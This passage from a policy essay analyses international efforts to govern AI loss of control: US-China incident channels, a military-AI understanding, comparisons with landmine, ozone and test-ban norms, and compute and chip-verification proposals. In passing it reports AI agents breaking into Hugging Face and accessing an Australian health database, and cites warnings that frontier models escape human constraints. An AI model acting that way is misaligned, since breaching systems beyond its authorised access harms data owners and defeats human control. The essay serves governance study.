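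Fu devoted much of the speech to access. He defended every country's right to choose its AI suppliers, criticised exclusive blocs, encouraged open-source AI and said the technology must not become a game for rich countries. He returned to these themes in the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he called the UN the main channel for governing technology and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers. China makes the same complaint about American export controls on AI chips.

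China has also created a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Fu told the Council in September 2026 that it had been set up in Shanghai and was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. He invited more countries to join. In Xinhua's account, he did not say that it would test models or set limits on them.

The clearest Chinese statements about control came from Xi and from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could and should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". In November, Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human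 survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

### Policy or positioning

American critics see China's support for the UN as a bid for influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese diplomats as being on an "AI governance" offensive. China risks little by supporting the UN while the United States refuses, because the offer will not be tested. Its support also appeals to developing countries, which want access to AI and make up most of the General Assembly. When other governments proposed more specific commitments in the Seoul ministers' statement, the Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris declaration, China did not sign them.

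The Qiushi essay is harder to explain as diplomacy, since the journal's main purpose is to guide party officials' thinking on policy. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator, was an earlier sign of official concern at home. It includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but it is not binding. An essay in a party journal likewise shows which views are acceptable without committing the government to act on them.

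Concern about AI risk and ambition can coexist, as they did when DuPont supported limits on CFCs that would also bind its competitors. But China's position contains a conflict. Fu asked for both tighter control of AI and more open-source AI in the same speech, and open-source AI is harder to control. A rule that stopped a leading Chinese laboratory from releasing a dangerous model would be much better evidence of China's policy than another speech.

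### The incident channel

The United States and China held only one round of official talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits that meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. AI came up again in trade talks the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused in those talks on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

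Both governments announced the result at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
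| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement does not use it. For now the two texts probably mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at practically all intellectual work, and if a later American government returned to that meaning, "SI incidents" would cover almost nothing. The new term also makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI.

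Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement requires each government to report its own accidents. If the AI channel covers only incidents that affect the other country, it would not have required the United States to tell China about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

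There is little public evidence that the arrangements are working. China said in late September that it was willing to continue the dialogue. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or any results, or to have said which offices run the incident channel.

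### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

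The understanding mainly concerns autonomous weapons and would not apply to an agent that escaped from a company's servers. The word "major" could also allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small attack. On the day Bessent spoke, the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons was in its last hours, and the United States had worked there to weaken the draft mandate. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

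The treasury secretary's statement ruling out attacks started by software may still be useful as a public commitment. A general who wanted to allow such attacks would now have to explain why they were contradicting a member of the president's own cabinet.

### A start or a substitute

A deal between the two leading powers can grow into a wider norm. The 1971 nuclear agreement led the Soviet Union to sign similar ones with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977, and more than a hundred states joined the test ban that three nuclear powers had negotiated in 1963. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an AI incident, other governments would have a definition to copy and less reason to fear that reporting incidents would disadvantage their companies. A strict bilateral rule could have most of a norm's effect before any other country adopted it, since the two countries have an estimated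 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the bilateral deal and the coalitions of like-minded states might eventually come together in UN processes.

The same deal could also make a wider norm seem unnecessary. Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council two days before the White House announced the channel, so the administration evidently sees no contradiction between the two. Nuclear command is a discouraging precedent. The United States and China jointly endorsed human control of it in 2024, but a year later, under a new president, the United States opposed a UN resolution on the subject. Private reports between two governments would also leave out countries such as Australia, whose health database an American AI agent had accessed.

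So far the second reading fits American behaviour better, while China has kept both options open by negotiating with Washington and praising the UN. But the agreements contain too little to replace a norm on loss of control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he interprets the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an attempt to stabilise relations without depending on the two leaders.

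Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in December. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) listed the summit as probably the last of their four meetings this year. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for the summit. As host, the United States has the most influence over the agenda, and it has already asked the other members to regulate AI less.

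## Which conditions came before norm cascades

Support from the most important states is one of nine conditions that theories of norms and histories of earlier campaigns link to rapid adoption. The table shows scores for seven cases on all nine. The scores for the five treaties describe conditions when governments adopted each one, and those for autonomous weapons and AI loss of control describe conditions in early December 2026.

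| Case | Gatekeeper adoption | Visible bodily harm | Agreed science | Clear line | Affordable substitutes | Forum no single state can block | Lead coalition | Critical-state support | Workable verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ozone (1987) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
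| Test ban of 1963 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Test ban of 1996 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI loss of control | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

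Landmines, ozone, the 1963 test ban and blinding lasers count as successes because their treaties entered into force and many states joined. The 1996 test ban is a mixed case because its treaty is not in force, but almost every government obeys it. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The disputed scores

Neither the ozone case nor the fallout case fully meets the gatekeeper condition. Scientific agencies did more than campaign groups to establish ozone as a serious problem, and opponents of fallout mostly had to build their own organisations. The UN's scientific panel has officially recognised the risk of loss of control, but it is not allowed to recommend a rule.

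Bodily harm from blinding lasers is the hardest to score. No army had used them in war to blind people permanently, which is a reason to score them "no". But Rosert and Sauer point out in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the weapon's effect was familiar, even though the weapon was new. People could imagine being blind, and doctors could explain that no artificial limb or surgery would make up for the loss. Blinding lasers therefore score "partly". Skin cancer from ozone loss and deaths from fallout also score "partly", but because nobody could tell which patients the gases or the bombs had harmed.

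Experts agreed on what landmines did to people, though estimates of how many were in the ground were unreliable. In 1963 the American government still played down the danger of fallout, in 1987 experts had not yet explained the ozone hole, and in 1996 they could not promise to detect the smallest nuclear explosions. On autonomous weapons, experts disagree about whether software will ever distinguish civilians from soldiers well enough. In September, 128 countries agreed on a definition that at least partly settles which weapons count as autonomous, though it may be loose.

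A substitute provides most of the benefits of whatever is banned. Retired commanders said armies could manage without landmines, but the United States disagreed in the case of Korea. In 1987, replacements for CFCs were feasible but not ready. In 1996, computer simulation could replace nuclear tests far better for the United States than for India. Remotely piloted drones can do much of what autonomous drones do, unless an enemy jams their signal.

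These facts explain the scores for forums and coalitions. Large consumers of CFCs could together have kept the ozone treaty from entering into force. The General Assembly got around India's veto of the 1996 test ban, but the treaty let any of 44 states block its entry into force. On AI, the Assembly can outvote any state but cannot bind it. The United States and Britain led the 1963 talks, so there was no separate coalition to win them over. About 50 governments demand strict negotiations on autonomous weapons, up from the 30 supporters of a ban that Rosert and Sauer counted in 2020. None has yet invited the others to write a treaty outside the existing forum, as Canada did for landmines.

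Britain and France joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the ban had only partial support from critical states. Verifying compliance with it depends mostly on members' own reports and on campaigners who check them. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. The ozone agreement counts as verifiable because a few companies made nearly all the gases, and air samples would eventually reveal large-scale cheating.

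### Necessary, sufficient and interchangeable conditions

A condition is necessary if no norm succeeds without it, and sufficient if every norm that has it succeeds. One norm that succeeds without the condition is enough to show that it isn't necessary, and one that fails despite having it is enough to show that it isn't sufficient. Cases that fit either claim don't prove it, however many there are.

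By this test, a forum without a veto is not necessary, since the 1963 test ban and the laser protocol both succeeded where any of the main parties could have blocked them. Verification is not necessary either, since the laser protocol has none. Gatekeeper adoption is not sufficient, because Human Rights Watch has campaigned on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without getting a treaty.

A clear line is the only condition present in all four successes. The 1996 test ban, which is not among the four, also had one, so a clear line is not sufficient. It may also be partly a result of agreement rather than a cause. A line that looks natural afterwards may only mark the point where the strongest states stopped objecting. Negotiators in 1963 left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the laser protocol exempted the lasers that armies wanted to keep.

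Six more conditions were at least partly present in every success: gatekeepers, visible harm, science, substitutes, a lead coalition and critical states. Of these, visible harm seems to best distinguish the successes from the other cases, because it was missing from both the mixed case and the failure. But visible harm would not be necessary either if it were judged absent in the case of blinding lasers, or if the 1996 test ban were counted as a success because states obey it.

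Some conditions can apparently substitute for others. Campaigners against landmines needed a forum without a veto because some great powers opposed them, whereas the 1963 test ban did not need one because the powers that mattered agreed. Efforts to restrict autonomous weapons have neither a veto-free forum nor that kind of agreement. Landmine campaigners could also point to vivid injuries, so they did not need complicated science, but it took science to reveal the danger from CFCs because nobody could see it. Verification matters less when a state would gain little by cheating, as with blinding lasers, and more when one secret violation could change the balance of power.

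### Why seven cases cannot settle causes

Three possible scores on nine conditions make 3⁹, or 19,683, possible rows, and the table has seven. Chance alone could easily produce a pattern. Suppose that none of the nine conditions had any effect, and that each was present in half of all cases at random. A given condition would turn up in all four successes with probability (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. The probability that at least one of the nine would do so is

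1 − (15/16)⁹ ≈ 44%.

If each condition were present in three quarters of all cases, the figure would be 97%. Common conditions therefore tend to look necessary even if they have no effect.

The cases are also not independent. Governments discussed lasers and landmines at the same review conference, the 1996 test ban grew out of the 1963 one, and veterans of the landmine campaign helped start the campaign on autonomous weapons. Anyone who scores the cases knowing how they ended may also score the successful ones too generously. Rosert and Sauer accept that their comparison of lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons cannot rank conditions or identify a sufficient combination. They say it confirms that the conditions they studied are necessary, but two successes that share a feature cannot establish that the feature is necessary.

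Another problem is that scholars and campaigners study landmines and ozone because those efforts succeeded. Their sample therefore contains few norms that had the same advantages but failed to spread. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, blames this bias on the special status that researchers give to norm entrepreneurs. *How Norms Die* (2014), a study of torture and assassination in American security policy, similarly criticises most of the literature for assuming that norms develop towards stricter control of states.

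### Weapons that campaigners ignored

A better test compares issues that attracted a campaign with similar issues that did not. Since the early 1990s, campaigns had led to bans on several weapons, but at least as many comparable weapons had escaped scrutiny. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had norms against them, with depleted uranium munitions and autonomous weapons, which then had no serious campaign. Carpenter attributes the difference more to the choices of gatekeepers than to norm entrepreneurs or states.

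Autonomous weapons soon provided a second test. Experts founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and it spent several years raising awareness among specialists. According to Rosert and Sauer, the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012 and 2013. The weapons had not changed much in the meantime, so the comparison comes close to isolating the gatekeeper's effect. Child soldiers, conflict diamonds and landmines also reached the global agenda when a mainstream organisation took them up, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

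This is good evidence that gatekeepers influence which issues governments discuss, but weaker evidence that they influence which norms governments adopt. Gatekeepers may also choose causes they correctly expect to win, which would make their influence look greater than it is.

Carpenter's comparison also weakens the case for visible harm as a condition. States banned blinding lasers even though there was no confirmed victim of the kind the ban was meant to prevent, while children born of wartime rape, whose suffering was real, never became a major cause. For AI, this means that loss of control did not need a disaster to reach the UN's agenda, and that being on the agenda is little indication of whether a rule will follow.

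### Do adopters accept the same norm?

The life cycle theory treats adoption as countable, which assumes that all adopters have accepted the same rule. The political scientist Antje Wiener questions this assumption. Wiener (2007) writes that norms have a "dual quality": they structure what people do, but people also keep remaking them, so a norm that is stable for a time always remains flexible. Wiener's *Enacting meaning-in-use* (2009) therefore proposes studying what the people involved take a norm to mean, especially in crises, when differences become visible.

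The objection applies especially to AI, because governments that endorse "human control" may mean control of weapons, control of AI systems or independence from foreign suppliers, and a count of endorsements combines all three. It applies less to the Montreal Protocol, which lists chemicals and dates. Still, disagreement about meaning does not always weaken a norm. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* describes how governments, courts and human rights groups constantly dispute the norm against impunity for international crimes but still agree that someone must seek justice for those crimes.

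*Contestation 'all the way down'* (2016) argues that Wiener's approach starts from the view that the meaning of norms is unstable but ends up treating norms as facts again. Some of this is unavoidable, since researchers have to hold a norm's meaning fixed while they measure whether it is spreading.

The tipping point is also hard to recognise. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that where a treaty exists, its entry into force may be a useful proxy for the critical mass a norm needs. The proxy works tolerably for landmines but fails for the 1996 test ban, which has never entered into force and so, by this measure, has never reached critical mass. A treaty's rule for entry into force may reflect how much the negotiators distrusted one another more than how much support the norm has.

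### Defenders of the status quo and norms that weaken

Bloomfield argues that the life cycle theory gives too little attention to antipreneurs, the defenders of the status quo, whose advantages are clearest when the existing rules are entrenched. Even then they can lose, as defenders of commercial whaling did to campaigners in 1982. Bloomfield tentatively suggests they lost because, apart from Japan, they were relatively small states facing stronger opponents. By contrast, the main opponent of international rules on AI is the United States.

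The American government promotes a norm of its own when it asks other countries to endorse AI opportunity. Since few international rules on AI are entrenched yet, it seems closer to what Bloomfield calls a "competitor entrepreneur" than to a mere defender of existing rules. The life cycle theory allows for competing norms during emergence, but it explains little about what happens when the state best able to spread a norm prefers a different one.

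Scholars also disagree about what happens after a norm has spread. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to examine why some challenged norms disappear while others only become narrower. The outcome depends first on whether the challengers are stronger than the defenders. If they are, a precise norm in a changing environment is likely to disappear, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances. A vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope.

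This fits the recent history of landmines well. The treaty allows no exceptions, so when the war in Ukraine changed their circumstances, Finland and its neighbours had to leave it rather than claim their mines were permitted. The norm survives because five states left and far more stayed. For AI, the argument implies that a precise prohibition would make violations obvious but might break down when governments' circumstances changed, while a vague duty of human control could last for decades but come to require almost nothing.

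*Why norms rarely die* replies that scholars are too quick to declare norms dead. It argues that the norms against the use of force, torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare are all still alive, though others have called them dead or dying. Compliance rises and falls, governments add exceptions, and interpretations shift. The paper is right to warn against treating every violation as a collapse, but a norm that could survive any amount of violation would have little practical use, so what governments still refrain from doing matters more. *International Norm Disputes*, which compares four contemporary disputes and two historical ones, offers a more useful sign. It finds that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of their core claims. A government that says an AI agent was under adequate control still accepts that control is needed, so the sign of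 weakening would be a government denying that need.

### Are interests enough?

Realists, who explain world politics by states' power and interests, would read the table differently. In every success, the states that joined could tolerate giving up what the agreement banned. Governments refused when they stood to lose a lot, as the United States did over Korea and Russia did over autonomous weapons. On this view, campaigners and scientists make agreements that states already want look like moral victories.

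Interests explain well which governments join and which stay out. They explain less well why governments change their minds, because a government's interests depend on what it believes, as they did with CFCs. The reasoning also becomes circular if a scholar infers a government's interests from its decision to sign and then uses them to explain that decision. A fair test would measure interests first, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tried to do for ozone, though their scheme put the United States in the wrong category.

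Finnemore and Sikkink reject the choice between norms and interests. They describe "strategic social construction", in which people calculate rationally how to change what others want or consider proper. They note that even E. H. Carr, often remembered as a founder of realism, thought politics needs both power and moral appeal. They recommend David Lumsdaine's study of foreign aid as a model for research, which tested predictions from rival explanations against a large body of evidence. Nobody can yet run a similar test for AI because so few governments have accepted AI norms that require sacrifices. Tallberg and colleagues list power, interests, ideas and non-state actors as possible explanations of global AI governance, but do not claim to know which matters most.

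Bloomfield reports that the great powers that rejected the landmine ban have largely followed it, especially by not selling mines, and offers this as evidence against a purely realist account. These powers have followed the ban more closely on trade than on use, and India's restraint on nuclear testing is better evidence against that account.

### What AI has and lacks

AI loss of control does not fully meet any condition in the table. It partly meets four, which are gatekeepers, science, forums and a lead coalition, and all four have improved since 2023. The UN now has a scientific panel that reports on the danger, the General Assembly has a yearly meeting on AI, and Finland and Norway have gathered a group of governments. The coalition is the easiest to strengthen, because it needs only a government willing to write a draft and set a date. The science will be harder to strengthen, because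 experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

The other five conditions are missing. Surgeons could point to mine victims, but nobody can point to a person whom an out-of-control AI agent has killed or injured. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made the danger more concrete, but they took only data.

There is no clear line because governments have not agreed on what to measure. The most exact proposals use computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They estimate that two existing open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B,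 took about four and five times as much computation as the ban would allow. The limit would be clear at signing, but it would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a dangerous model, whereas a CFC molecule does the same damage every year. The plan therefore also restricts research on algorithms, where the boundary between forbidden and permitted work is much harder to draw.

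Whether governments need a substitute for what they give up depends on the norm. Incident reporting requires none, since it forbids nothing. Under a ban on superintelligence, the substitute would be existing AI, which Scher and colleagues would preserve. That might satisfy many users, but not a government that wants an advantage over its rival, because the rival would have the same substitute. Nuclear testing raised the same problem in 1963, but each side could keep testing underground. AI has no obvious equivalent that would let the competition continue safely.

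Support from critical states has grown slightly, with an incident channel between the United States and China, but the United States still opposes wider rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect an agreement between the two countries to bring in nearly all others, through American and Chinese influence and, if necessary, sanctions. This route is closer to the 1963 test ban than to the landmine ban, and it would hardly need a tipping point. However, Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their plan does not exist.

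Verification has the best chance of moving from "no" to "partly", because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that governments track new chips, find existing ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access, which is more than Khrushchev would accept for seismic stations. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them.

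### What scholars make of the analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the most thorough survey of such comparisons, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works regularly list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it develops very fast, private companies lead it, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and governments do not agree on its risks as they did on nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Many of the works therefore conclude that nobody should simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency.

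Hatz still considers the comparison useful, because it can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail and make ambitious proposals respectable. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Similar ideas for AI are easier to discuss because serious politicians proposed that plan. The plan also failed, and one of the reviewed works attributes the Soviet rejection to the belief that it would preserve American dominance. China could well reject an AI treaty that froze the American lead for the same reason. Hatz also relays a warning that a single famous case cannot show what would have happened under another policy.

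Scholars of verification disagree about how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Mauricio Baker, in a work Hatz reviewed, argues that governments could reduce the problems of AI verification to a level they have handled before if they focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Others expect any comparable system to fail because of software. The disagreement is partly about timing, because seismologists had decades to improve their instruments between the first test-ban talks and the 1996 treaty.

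Every earlier case differs from AI most in speed. The landmine coalition took fourteen months to get from Axworthy's invitation to the signing, which diplomats regard as extremely fast. METR recently found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about fifteenfold in fourteen months. An AI treaty could be out of date before it entered into force unless members could revise it by vote, as they can with the ozone limits. Hatz notes that researchers looking for lessons have moved from the nuclear politics of the 1940s to later arms control, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can publish.

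Private development separates AI from earlier cases less than the nuclear comparison implies, because companies also made CFCs. In the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar who worked for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, argues that states can still control markets and chips, but that a few firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. DuPont had similar power over CFCs. The more important difference is that DuPont expected to sell the replacements, while a leading AI laboratory that stopped would lose the market for its main product to a competitor. Governments that hope AI will make their whole economy grow also have more to lose than those that gave up CFCs.

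The last difference is when the harm arrives. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, citing the world wars and Hiroshima, and gives the Montreal Protocol as an example of what swift action can achieve. On climate change, by contrast, scientists largely agree but governments still struggle to act, and Chesterman considers AI a harder case because it moves faster and lacks such a consensus. The claim about crises also suffers from selection bias, since many terrible events produced no institution. But governments did learn from the repeated injuries caused by fallout and landmines, and after each one they could still respond to the next. In the worst cases of loss of control, people could no longer correct the system, so the event that convinced every government might come too late for a rule to help.
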